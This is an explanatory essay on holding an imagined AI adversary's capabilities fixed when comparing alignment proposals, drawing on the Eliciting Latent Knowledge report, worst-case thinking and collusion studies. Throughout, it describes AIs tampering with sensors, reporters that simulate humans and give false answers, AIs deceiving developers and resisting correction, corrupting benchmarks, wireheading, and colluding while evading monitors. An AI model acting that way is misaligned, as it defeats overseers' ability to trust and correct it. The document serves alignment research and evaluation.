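# Holding the adversary's capabilities constant when comparing AI alignment proposals

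## What does a worst-case analysis of an alignment proposal assume about the AI?

An alignment proposal is a proposed method of training or overseeing an AI so that it does what its developers intend. Many proposals are meant for AIs that know more than the people supervising them, and testing a proposal on such an AI may reveal a flaw too late. Researchers therefore often analyze a proposal on paper first. They imagine an AI whose developers follow the proposal and look for something that goes wrong. Worst-case analysis is the strictest form of this, in which a proposal fails if it breaks down in any situation the analysis allows, however unlikely.

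The result of a worst-case analysis depends on which situations it allows, and most of all on how capable the imagined AI can be. A researcher who tests two proposals against imagined AIs with different capabilities learns little about which proposal is better.

The standard way to state such assumptions in computer security is a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, capabilities, knowledge and access. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberate attack, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, a defence for an image classifier may hold against an attacker who can alter each pixel only slightly but will fail against one who can rewrite the classifier's internal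 parameters, so nobody can say whether it works until its designers specify the attacker.

The American standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and counts permission to query a model as a capability. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude against machine-learning systems, lists access separately. This separation is useful for alignment because an AI's capabilities, such as how much it can compute, stay the same whichever scheme it faces, but its access, such as whether it can read its overseers' notes, depends on the scheme.

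Carlini and colleagues also give a numerical reason for analyzing the worst case. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so a tester who relies on them can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. But an adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

### The builder-breaker game

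The best-known worst-case work on alignment comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about how to get an AI to tell people what it has learned about the world when they cannot check its answers.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owners do not know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI does it for them. The core of this AI is the predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the SmartVault searches for actions whose forecasts score well. Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera,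 so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since it correctly forecasts what the camera shows afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The difficulty is to train the reporter so that it answers honestly even where no human could catch a false answer. They attack this with a game between a builder, who proposes schemes, and a breaker, who describes how they fail. The first round goes like this:

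1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Developers train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, for example about scenes in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope that the reporter will go on to answer harder questions honestly.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a possible world that includes an account of how the AI works inside. Here the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The humans reason with a Bayes net too, but a different one.
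3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce. This is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the humans' variables and reads off the answer. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and turns that into "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the action sequence, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.
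5. The builder may contest the scenario, either by demanding more detail and looking for contradictions in it, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at the last step, the breaker has to find another counterexample. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find another strategy. In this round the breaker wins. The two reporters give identical answers to every training question, so they score equally well, and nobody can say in advance which one training will find. Mistakes by the human graders would make matters worse, because the human simulator copies the mistakes and earns a better score for it. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave such mistakes aside, since the strategy is already in trouble with perfect labels. (Their later rounds, with richer training data and with penalties meant to favour honesty, ended in further counterexamples.)

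Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real predictor would consist of one tidy Bayes net, but they require only that a test case involve no logical contradiction or physical impossibility. A strategy must still work if the predictor is built this way, however unlikely that is. They also think it would be odd for a method to succeed with a messy AI and fail with a simple one. But they accept that messiness may change when a method fails. In what they call a caricature, a method that works for a Bayes net of up to a billion parameters might work for a realistic AI of up to a trillion. This matters when comparing proposals, because it means a scheme can be sound up to some size of AI and unsound beyond it.

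The rules set a minimum for the AI's abilities but no maximum. To win, the breaker must argue that the AI understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that the AI knew this. A false answer given out of ignorance doesn't count against the proposal. The Bayes-net test case specifies how the predictor reasons but not how much it can compute. A footnote suggests imagining that it lists every possible world, and adds that an approximate method would be more realistic.

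*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption about ability explicitly. It restates the problem in causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect that include an agent's decisions and the score it trains on. The agents are "robustly capable", meaning that they choose the best policy under every change in their environment, and the proofs ignore differences in computing power. Suppose an evaluator grades such an agent's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another *may* still produce the simulator. The second result confirms a general version of the breaker's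 move in the SmartVault round. It doesn't show how often the bad outcome would occur, but a worst-case argument doesn't need that information. The pair of reporters remains a common way to explain the problem, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

### Which failures count

Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano explained the thinking behind the game in an essay, *My research methodology*. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a proposal as soon as he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or turns out uncompetitive, meaning that developers who adopted it would fall well behind those who ignore safety. To count as competitive in the SmartVault work, a solution may use only slightly more computation than training the same AI without any safeguard.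 This limit grows with the AI, so it constrains the proposal but not the AI's size.

This rule depends heavily on what counts as "plausible", and Christiano tests a story's plausibility by adding detail. In one of his stories, an AI that picks plans whose predicted videos please human judges gains influence in ways that people cannot see and uses it to stage a convincing fiction for the cameras. He then considers how this could happen. The AI might change some configuration files to open a security hole that nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Or it might be asked to design a computing cluster and corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Adding detail to an incoherent story tends to expose the incoherence, or to show that the story implies something about the world that researchers may want to rule out by assumption.

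One of Christiano's own stories turned out to be impossible. It was aimed at imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for models of the world that humans can understand and that still predict the data well. He imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms, so that familiar things like people and diamonds never appear in its model. This was impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. He then revised the story so that the AI reasons roughly about some parts of the world. Such an AI could still use concepts alien to humans, so the same difficulty returns. The revision corrected an error, but it also changed the AI. The rules allow the breaker to do this, since the aim is to find out whether one proposal can fail at all.

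Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano in the comments how compelling a failure story must be to send him back to designing algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. Another commenter asked whether he meant plausible failures or any failure that is logically and physically possible. Christiano saw no need for a firm line, and was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible as work went on. This is sensible for a search meant to end with one good algorithm, but a proposal examined late may be tested against stranger stories than one examined early. In the essay, he concedes that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise" about what makes a story plausible and which facts about reality a proposal may rely on. He does exclude stories in which the AI is too weak to be worth worrying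 about, which again sets a minimum for the AI's capabilities.

### Why assume the worst?

People often object that the worst-case scenarios used to analyze alignment proposals are far-fetched. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) argues that researchers assume the worst for several different reasons, that they often confuse these reasons, and that each calls for its own reply to the objection.

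A misaligned AI may optimise against the people who check its plans. If ten clever people look for hidden traps in those plans, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Harmful plans may well be rare among possible plans, but a powerful process is selecting for them. An objector has to show that this selection doesn't happen, that harmful plans don't exist, or that they are too hard for the AI to find.

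In other cases, nothing selects for harm, but most of the available options are bad. Shlegeris's example is Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training can produce a deceptive AI in more ways than it can produce a robustly aligned one. The reply in these cases is to deny that the bad outcome is far-fetched and argue about how common bad options are.

A third motive is generality. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. They can keep the assumption while granting that it is unlikely to be true, at least until someone convinces them that it makes the problem insoluble.

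The remaining reasons concern where to spend effort. Extra work may do the most good in worlds where success and failure are about equally likely, so a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe below one half should prepare for worlds somewhat worse than expected, and one who puts it above one half should prepare for better ones. There may also be a hundred separate dangers, each as unlikely as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data, and removing them one by one is worth somebody's time. In both cases, Shlegeris would concede that the scenario is unlikely but still defend the work. He also lists the reason that plans tend to be too optimistic, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, but offers no separate reply for it.

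Only the first two reasons concern what the AI will be like, and Shlegeris admits that he had been mixing them up until shortly before he wrote. A misaligned AI looks for a way past its overseers. If some routes are blocked, it takes another, so a partial defence achieves very little. Stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, has no aim of causing harm. If a few of the models it might produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the candidates were aligned, Shlegeris says, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving, whereas a determined adversary choosing from the same candidates would pick a dangerous one every time.

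The "adversary" in a worst-case analysis may be an agent or only an unlucky fact about what a model learned. The SmartVault example has elements of both. The human simulator is a reporter that training might happen to find, and it neither plans nor resists anyone. But once it is in place, the vault's search for good-looking futures favours tampering that humans cannot detect, so the search works against the overseers. The breaker may invoke either, and ARC counts the result as a failure even if it is improbable, because it wants strategies that keep working however far models are scaled up and whatever they learn. Shlegeris's distinction suggests that treating an unlucky training outcome as if an enemy had chosen it may lead to rejecting a proposal that would nearly always work.

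The distinction also affects what limiting the adversary means. If the adversary is an agent, a limit restricts how much it can compute and what it knows, whereas if it is an unlucky outcome of training, a limit restricts which learned models the breaker may propose.

Current practice does not set fixed limits on the AI that a worst-case analysis assumes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends "alignment stress tests", in which a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for counterexamples to the argument that a scheme is safe. The red team may choose anything the argument leaves unspecified, and the testers may give it unrealistic advantages to make the test more conservative. This is prudent when testing a single scheme, but it can make a comparison of two schemes misleading. If one red team imagined an AI that knows physics no human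 knows, while the other imagined an AI no cleverer than its overseers, the scheme that survived could be the worse of the two. Researchers comparing two proposals therefore need to hold some assumptions about the AI fixed.

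## When does a change of adversary make a comparison invalid?

A fair comparison of two alignment proposals tests both against the same set of imagined AIs, called the adversary class. Researchers can define this class with a capability bound, a written upper limit on what an adversary can do, such as how much it can compute or how far it can plan in secret. The class includes every adversary the bound allows, and a proposal is safe under the bound if it withstands all of them.

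Two schemes can be compared soundly even if they fail against different adversaries, as long as the breaker chose both adversaries from the same class. If the breaker has a larger class to choose from when attacking one scheme than the other, the difference in results may come entirely from the difference in classes. It is fair for the breaker to study a scheme before choosing an adversary, because a misaligned AI would look for the weaknesses of whatever scheme it was actually under. A breaker who had to choose in advance might pick an AI that the scheme happens to handle well.

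Enlarging the class of adversaries can make a scheme harder to defend, but never easier. If a larger class B contains every adversary in class A, a scheme that withstands everything in B also withstands everything in A. But a scheme broken by an adversary that is in B and not in A may still be safe against all of A.

A comparison can remain valid when the adversary changes. Suppose one scheme has withstood every adversary in a class, and a particular adversary has broken its rival. If that adversary belongs to the class, the first scheme has withstood the AI that broke its rival, so it is the better scheme against that class. If the adversary lies outside the class, the comparison is invalid because nobody knows how the first scheme would fare against it. When each scheme has failed against a different adversary, an easy check is to try each adversary on the other scheme.

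### An example with three schemes

Suppose that adversaries differ in only two ways. Hidden planning depth, *s*, is the number of steps an AI can plan ahead without its overseers being able to read the plan. Coordination, *c*, is 1 if the AI can secretly coordinate with other AIs and 0 if it cannot. There are three schemes:

- P breaks if *c* = 1.
- Q breaks if *s* is at least 100.
- R breaks if *s* is at least 500.

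One critic breaks P with the adversary (10, 1), which plans only ten steps ahead but can coordinate. Another breaks Q with (1000, 0), which plans a thousand steps ahead but cannot coordinate. These counterexamples don't show which scheme is better. If the critics exchange adversaries, P withstands (1000, 0) and Q withstands (10, 1). Neither adversary is stronger overall, because one plans further ahead and the other can coordinate.

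A ranking of P and Q requires a bound, and different bounds give different rankings:

| Capability bound | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* up to 50, *c* = 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| *s* up to 50, *c* up to 1 | breaks | safe | safe |
| *s* up to 200, *c* up to 1 | breaks | breaks | safe |
| *s* up to 1000, *c* = 0 | safe | breaks | breaks |
| *s* up to 1000, *c* up to 1 | breaks | breaks | breaks |

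Developers should prefer Q to P if they expect AIs that plan poorly but may coordinate, and P if they expect AIs that plan far ahead but cannot coordinate.

The choice between Q and R is easier because R withstands every adversary that Q withstands, as well as any with *s* from 100 to 499, whether or not it can coordinate. R therefore dominates Q, and no shared bound can favour Q. But a shared bound can hide R's advantage, since both schemes are safe when *s* goes no higher than 50 and both break when it goes up to 1000. Testing the schemes against different adversaries can make Q look better. If one team tests R against (1000, 0) while another tests Q against (50, 0), R fails and Q survives.

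A bound may also allow combinations that will never occur. Alignment researchers disagree about whether very capable AIs could be kept from coordinating. If the ability to coordinate comes with the ability to plan, no real AI resembles (1000, 0), and P's success under the bound "*s* up to 1000, *c* = 0" is weak evidence that P would work on a very capable AI. Stating the bound at least lets critics raise this objection.

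### Limits that researchers can measure

Hidden planning depth has a rough counterpart in real language models. Most of them are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by passing the preceding text through a fixed number of layers. To reason for longer, a transformer has to write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, and read them back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can do between one readable step and the next. It represents the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, most of them on two numbers, and defines the model's opaque serial depth as the number of operations on the longest path that avoids any readable step.

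Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such limits by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Architecture can matter far more than size. In a standard transformer, depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but in a network with recurrent blocks, which carry a hidden state from one token to the next, it can grow in proportion to that length. The Gemma figures count elementary operations such as additions, so they can't be used directly as the *s* in the example, but they show that hidden reasoning can be given a numerical limit.

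Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of this measure stated as a bound, "depth at most D". They treat a step as readable only if the model originally learned to produce human-understandable material there and nobody has since repurposed that output to carry another kind of data. Developers can calculate the depth before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment, so a researcher could fix D before seeing how any scheme performs. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy, because ordinary later training can make a chain of thought much harder to read without changing D. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the computational depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

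None of these papers ranks alignment schemes by such a limit, but researchers have done something similar with image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture may change each colour value by up to a small fixed amount, which serves as the capability bound. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked the same classifiers under several such limits, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. One of the classifiers was trained on attacked images (adversarial training), and another with a "robust loss", an objective that penalises errors an attacker could cause.

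| Largest change to a colour value | Error with adversarial training | Error with robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training does better at the smallest limit and worse at the other two. Each row is a fair comparison because both classifiers face the same limit, but requiring a shared limit doesn't settle which limit to use. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two sets of limits with none in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every limit in the first set and the other does better at every limit in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three major conferences reported results for only one limit.

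Risse and colleagues propose plotting each classifier's error against the whole range of limits on the adversary. The ranking of two classifiers changes where their curves cross, and a curve that stays below another throughout corresponds roughly to dominance. The curves may also reveal designs that depend too heavily on one limit. In two data sets, the error of a classifier trained for a particular limit changed slope at about that limit, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. An alignment scheme designed to pass one agreed bound could similarly fail against an AI slightly more capable than that bound assumes.

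### Capability and access

A comparison can hold the AI's capabilities constant even if the AI has different opportunities under each scheme. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that an AI's surroundings provide, such as internet access, permission to run code or the chance to prompt other AIs. Affordances partly determine how close an AI can come to the absolute limit of its capabilities in a given setting. They are part of the AI's access, which a scheme may legitimately change.

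If scheme P trains two models to check each other and scheme Q trains only one, P creates an opportunity for collusion that Q lacks. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, describe collusion as a risk specific to systems of several model instances, some of which may secretly work together while each message looks harmless. In simulated committees of three to eight AI agents, they instructed one or more agents to steer the group towards a particular option, and gave those agents a private channel if there was more than one. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, which left a monitor of the public discussion with little to detect.

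The adversary (10, 1) can coordinate under either scheme, but it has a partner only under P, so the same ability breaks P and is useless against Q. This difference should count against P, because P's designers introduced the second model. But it would be a mistake to assume *c* = 1 when testing P and *c* = 0 when testing another scheme with two models. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can imagine moving the AI from one scheme to the other. The comparison is sound if the AI loses an advantage because the new scheme removes an opportunity, and invalid if it loses the advantage only because the researcher has started to imagine a less able AI.

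This boundary is not always clear. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that future AIs may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them further affordances, so an AI may use its capabilities to gain access. An analysis can account for this by specifying what the AI can reach at the start and letting its capabilities determine what else it obtains. A scheme may also restrict the AI itself, perhaps by forbidding architectures that permit long stretches of hidden reasoning. Its supporters may then claim credit for a smaller *s* if they show that the restriction works, but they can't simply write a lower limit into the bound when testing their own scheme.

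### What the defenders have

Whether a scheme withstands an adversary also depends on what its defenders can use, including staff, computing power and interpretability tools, which help them work out what is going on inside a model. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris gives the example of relaxed adversarial training. In this family of proposals, an opponent looks for descriptions of situations where an AI would misbehave, because constructing the situations may be too hard. Training then penalises the AI for its predicted misbehaviour. Researchers who develop these schemes assume that they have no interpretability tools. They don't believe this will be true, but they want an alternative to relying on such tools.

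This is reasonable for developing a scheme, but it makes the result hard to compare with others. Suppose another team proposes to read an AI's intentions from its internal workings, and assumes that interpretability tools are very good. If relaxed adversarial training fails while the other proposal succeeds, the difference may be due entirely to the tools. A fair comparison would assume the same state of interpretability research for both teams and let each use or ignore the tools. It would then be fair for a scheme that can't use good tools to lose to one that can.

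The same kind of one-way rule applies to defenders' resources as to adversary classes. A scheme that succeeds without interpretability tools should still succeed with them, provided that adding them does no harm. So if, against the same adversaries, relaxed adversarial training succeeded without the tools and its rival failed with them, the unequal assumptions would only strengthen the case for relaxed adversarial training.

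### Opposite counterexamples

In the builder-breaker game, a breaker may attack two plans by making opposite assumptions about the AI. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) illustrates this with wireheading, in which an AI trained by reward seizes control of the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If a plan depends on the AI not wireheading, the breaker asks, "What if the agent wireheads?" If a plan depends on wireheading, the breaker asks what happens if the agent doesn't. Demski thinks readers who mistake these questions for predictions conclude that alignment researchers are confident AIs will wirehead. The actual claim is only that feedback alone can't rule out an AI that has learned to pursue good feedback, just as the training questions couldn't rule out the human simulator in the SmartVault.

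The breaker uses a different AI against each plan but chooses both from the same class of possible AIs. The comparison would become invalid only if someone then judged a third plan against AIs that wirehead and ignored the others. But the two counterexamples don't show which plan is better, because each plan survives the AI that breaks the other. Demski wrote that the two plans were about equally doomed. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who commented as TurnTrout, asked whether the two failures were really equally probable, and called the plan that relied on wireheading "totally doomed".

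Turner's main objection was that the game leads researchers to discard simple proposals too early. They assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In a simple proposal of his own, developers take a network that has learned to predict and imitate data, and reward it for approaching a diamond. Turner conjectured that such a network wouldn't yet model its own training process in detail. If the early rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, later training might keep building on that concept, and the network might never develop a desire to manipulate the training process. He granted that this argument could fail. But he thought researchers tended to conclude from a counterexample that basic reinforcement learning wouldn't work, when they should have asked under what conditions the AI would come to model its feedback.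 Experiments could help answer that question.

Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. He sees the game as a search, in which researchers should return to an abandoned idea if the alternatives turn out worse. If the breaker identifies an assumption that experiments can test, the builder can respond by testing it. Not every counterexample has to count against a plan, either. If a plan needs at least one of ten coin flips to come up heads, the possibility that all ten come up tails may be worrying enough to reject it, but with billions of flips the builder can ignore that possibility. Turner accepted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and not necessarily the idealised version. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's systems to much more capable ones.

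They still disagreed about what happens as networks grow. Demski found Turner's conjecture sensible for smaller networks. He argued that in a large enough network, some randomly initialised part would already model the training process by chance, and training might strengthen that part along with the intended one. Turner expected this argument to fail because early training should favour simpler features, though he wasn't very confident. Stating a limit on network size would have clarified the dispute, because Demski's argument gives little reason to reject the diamond proposal below a certain size. Above that size, they would still have to settle whether the argument is right.

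Turner also observed that one could make the same argument against any loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so if the argument was correct, no loss function would be safe. He didn't count this against the argument, but he doubted that Demski believed it. He objected instead that early training could strengthen many different motivations, and that the argument favoured one of them without good reason. One reply suggested that the argument might explain why alignment is so hard. A critic can consistently accept or reject the argument, but it would be inconsistent to use it to reject Turner's proposal and then accept another proposal that also relied on a loss function.

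### Isolated demands for rigor

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) named this kind of inconsistency in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies only where it suits them. Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Heraclitus tells ranchers that their cows have changed since they bought them and so no longer belong to them, but he expects his bank to return his deposits, which by the same argument would no longer belong to him.

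Another of Alexander's examples is closer to the comparison of alignment proposals. An imaginary Science Czar receives a study showing that minimum wages help the economy. The Czar asks for stronger statistical significance, then for a randomised trial, and then worries that negative results went unpublished. Each of these objections is reasonable, but the Czar then accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof that minimum wages do harm. The unfairness lies in holding the two sides to different standards, so someone who saw only the Czar's objections to the favourable studies would not notice it.

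A breaker can make a comparison invalid by imagining a more capable AI each time a scheme they dislike survives, and a weak one when testing a scheme they favour. This is true even if each counterexample is correct. It can also happen without bias, since two teams working separately can easily imagine different AIs. Alexander's test is to ask whether the critic would apply the same argument elsewhere. He says that if he had known nothing about probability theory, he would have checked a probabilistic argument for the truth of the Gospels by seeing whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. For alignment, this means taking the AI that broke one scheme and testing the other scheme against it.

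Testing every scheme against the same adversary may not be enough to rank them. The adversary (1000, 1) breaks P, Q and R, so a critic who always uses it is fair to all three but gives developers no way to choose among them. To rank them, the critic also has to test all three under a lower cap on the adversary's capabilities, and explain why AIs within that cap are worth defending against.

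## Did the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report assume the same AI in every counterexample?

The imagined AI was not the same throughout the Alignment Research Center's worst-case analysis. After the SmartVault's first round, Christiano and colleagues went through eight more strategies and found a counterexample to each, but they never fully described the AI. Each time, the breaker specified whatever would defeat the strategy and left everything else open. However, the breaker mostly added features and rarely removed any. If one AI could have all of these features at once, it would defeat every strategy, and the comparison would be fair.

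### Strategies that change the training data

At the end of the first round, an honest reporter (the direct translator) and a bad one (the human simulator) gave the same answer to every training question. In the next three strategies, the builder looks for training questions that the two would answer differently.

One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer would then give wrong answers in training. The breaker replies with a better simulator, which does the best inference it can within the human's model of the world, like an observer who checks for all hundred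 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator. It fails later, when the AI running the vault uses an attack that relies on something missing from the human model, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless. So the breaker assumes that the AI knows some physics that people don't, and that the reporter can reason well in human terms.

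The builder then tries to improve the human model, with AI assistants that run experiments and explain what they find. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. They object that the predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, and there is no particular reason to think people could gain the same knowledge through steps they understand with a similar amount of computation. For example, a model that had to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicted the protein's shape. They concede in a footnote that a builder could refute this objection by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. But it's hard to see how a builder could fault a breaker who simply answers "no" to every suggestion of another way to learn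 some fact.

Imitative generalisation is meant to close this gap by searching for the change to the human model that lets people predict the data best. The breaker supposes that the best model has no variables for familiar things like diamonds and robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but still not know how to label what happened to the diamond. This AI is the same as the previous one, except that its way of thinking shares few concepts with ours.

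### Strategies that penalise the reporter

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, and turned to penalties that might favour the direct translator even when both reporters answer equally well.

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the direct translator only has to record where each human concept sits in the predictor. This may well work if the predictor is fairly small, so the breaker makes it very large. A larger predictor could model the world as molecules instead of rigid bodies, and still larger ones as atoms or fields. At each finer level, the direct translator needs a longer translation to count the people in a room, while the human simulator stays the same size, until eventually the simulator is simpler. The adversary has clearly changed here, because nothing in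 the earlier rounds required a large predictor.

Penalising computation time runs into the same problem. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, an honest answer may require looking at a great many of them. The human simulator also needs computation to infer what a person would believe, and some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. The breaker has to assume that the training questions never require inference that hard. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever designer might find questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for an honest reporter.

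The builder can also penalise reporters for relying on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes last. An honest reporter can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator should need the finished video, because a fake screen might tear at the end and reveal the thief. In the counterexample, a careful robber first tampers with the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft will happen. If each further step of prediction takes a great deal of computation, a reporter saves a lot of it by stopping there and answering that the diamond is safe.

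Another penalty relies on the direct translator working with only one particular predictor. If the predictor's internal variables changed, the direct translator would produce gibberish, but the human simulator would still work because it needs only the video and the actions. So the builder penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The breaker's bad reporter memorises what its own predictor looks like, quickly spot-checks it before each answer, and outputs nonsense if anything has changed. It now works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. Memorising a complicated predictor would make this reporter complex, so the breaker assumes a predictor that is simple to describe.

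The last penalty is for answers that look inconsistent across situations. In Christiano and colleagues' example, whenever the vault repeatedly accesses a certain part of its memory, it has a 49% chance of faking the video and a 1% chance of stopping the robber, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People notice the memory accesses but don't understand them, and would expect the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time. The human simulator splits the predictor's 50% between the two explanations it knows, so it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It puts the chance of both at only 0.5%, although unrelated events with those odds would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator shows no such pattern, so overseers could search for odd correlations and penalise them.

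A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by adjusting its answers to remove the correlation. It would first have to find out where people's expectations are wrong, and running a huge predictor many times to do this would take more computation than answering honestly. The breaker therefore assumes that a model of intermediate size exists. If the human model has size *N*, the intermediate one might have size 2*N* and the predictor a trillion times *N*, so the reporter could consult the intermediate model often and still save computation. This is perhaps the least secure assumption, since a model only twice the size of the human one would have to reveal most of the human errors that matter. Christiano and colleagues concede that their general argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive.

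### Can one AI have all these features?

The table lists what each counterexample requires. "Open" means the breaker did not need to specify the feature, and a "tight" budget means the counterexample relies on the limit on computation.

| Strategy | Size of predictor | Length of its description | Inference in the human's model | Compute budget | Looking consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator labels the data | open | open | good enough to follow the operator | open | not needed |
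| AI help for humans | open | open | best effort, in an improved model | tight | not needed |
| Imitative generalisation | open | open | open | tight | not needed |
| Penalty on complexity | very large | open | open | open | not needed |
| Penalty on computation time | very large | open | easy | open | not needed |
| Penalty on downstream variables | very large | open | people's beliefs foreseeable early | open | not needed |
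| Penalty on working with many predictors | very large | short | open | open | not needed |
| Penalty on inconsistency | very large | open | easy | open | possible and cheap |

Most rows are easy to reconcile, but the penalties on complexity and on working with many predictors fail for opposite kinds of predictor. The complexity penalty fails if the predictor is very large, and the other fails if the predictor is simple to describe. A builder who used both penalties might hope that no single predictor could defeat both.

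Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor can be both. A model of physics may track an enormous number of atoms while applying the same few laws to each. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor knows the rules and reasons about individual cells. The humans see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. The rules stay the same however large the grid is. But an honest reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so the reporter's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues expect to grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, honesty is the more complex policy even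 though the predictor is simple. It also takes more computation time, because the honest reporter has to check every cell.

This is difficult to carry over to the real world, because a predictor of real events must know how the atoms are arranged at the start as well as the laws they obey. Some of those atoms make up people, so the starting arrangement includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology, and that can't be short. Christiano and colleagues answer that both reporters describe this human part equally well, so the choice between them depends on the rest of the predictor. They doubt that the objection can rescue the penalty but don't consider the question completely settled.

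If they are right, a single AI defeats all eight strategies. The comparison is then fair but ends in a tie, although the strategies may still perform differently against easier AIs. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in the many-predictors penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they apparently consider the typical case. If they had to make a powerful AI safe with little preparation, they say they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat an action as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering.

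### The limit on the builder

The AI-help strategy fails only because it may need too many resources, so whether it fails depends on how much the builder is allowed to use. The formal problem statement by Christiano and colleagues limits the extra computation for training. It also requires the finished model to run in similar time to the AI without the safeguard, and to do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra resources needed for the safeguard would grow more slowly than those needed for the AI.

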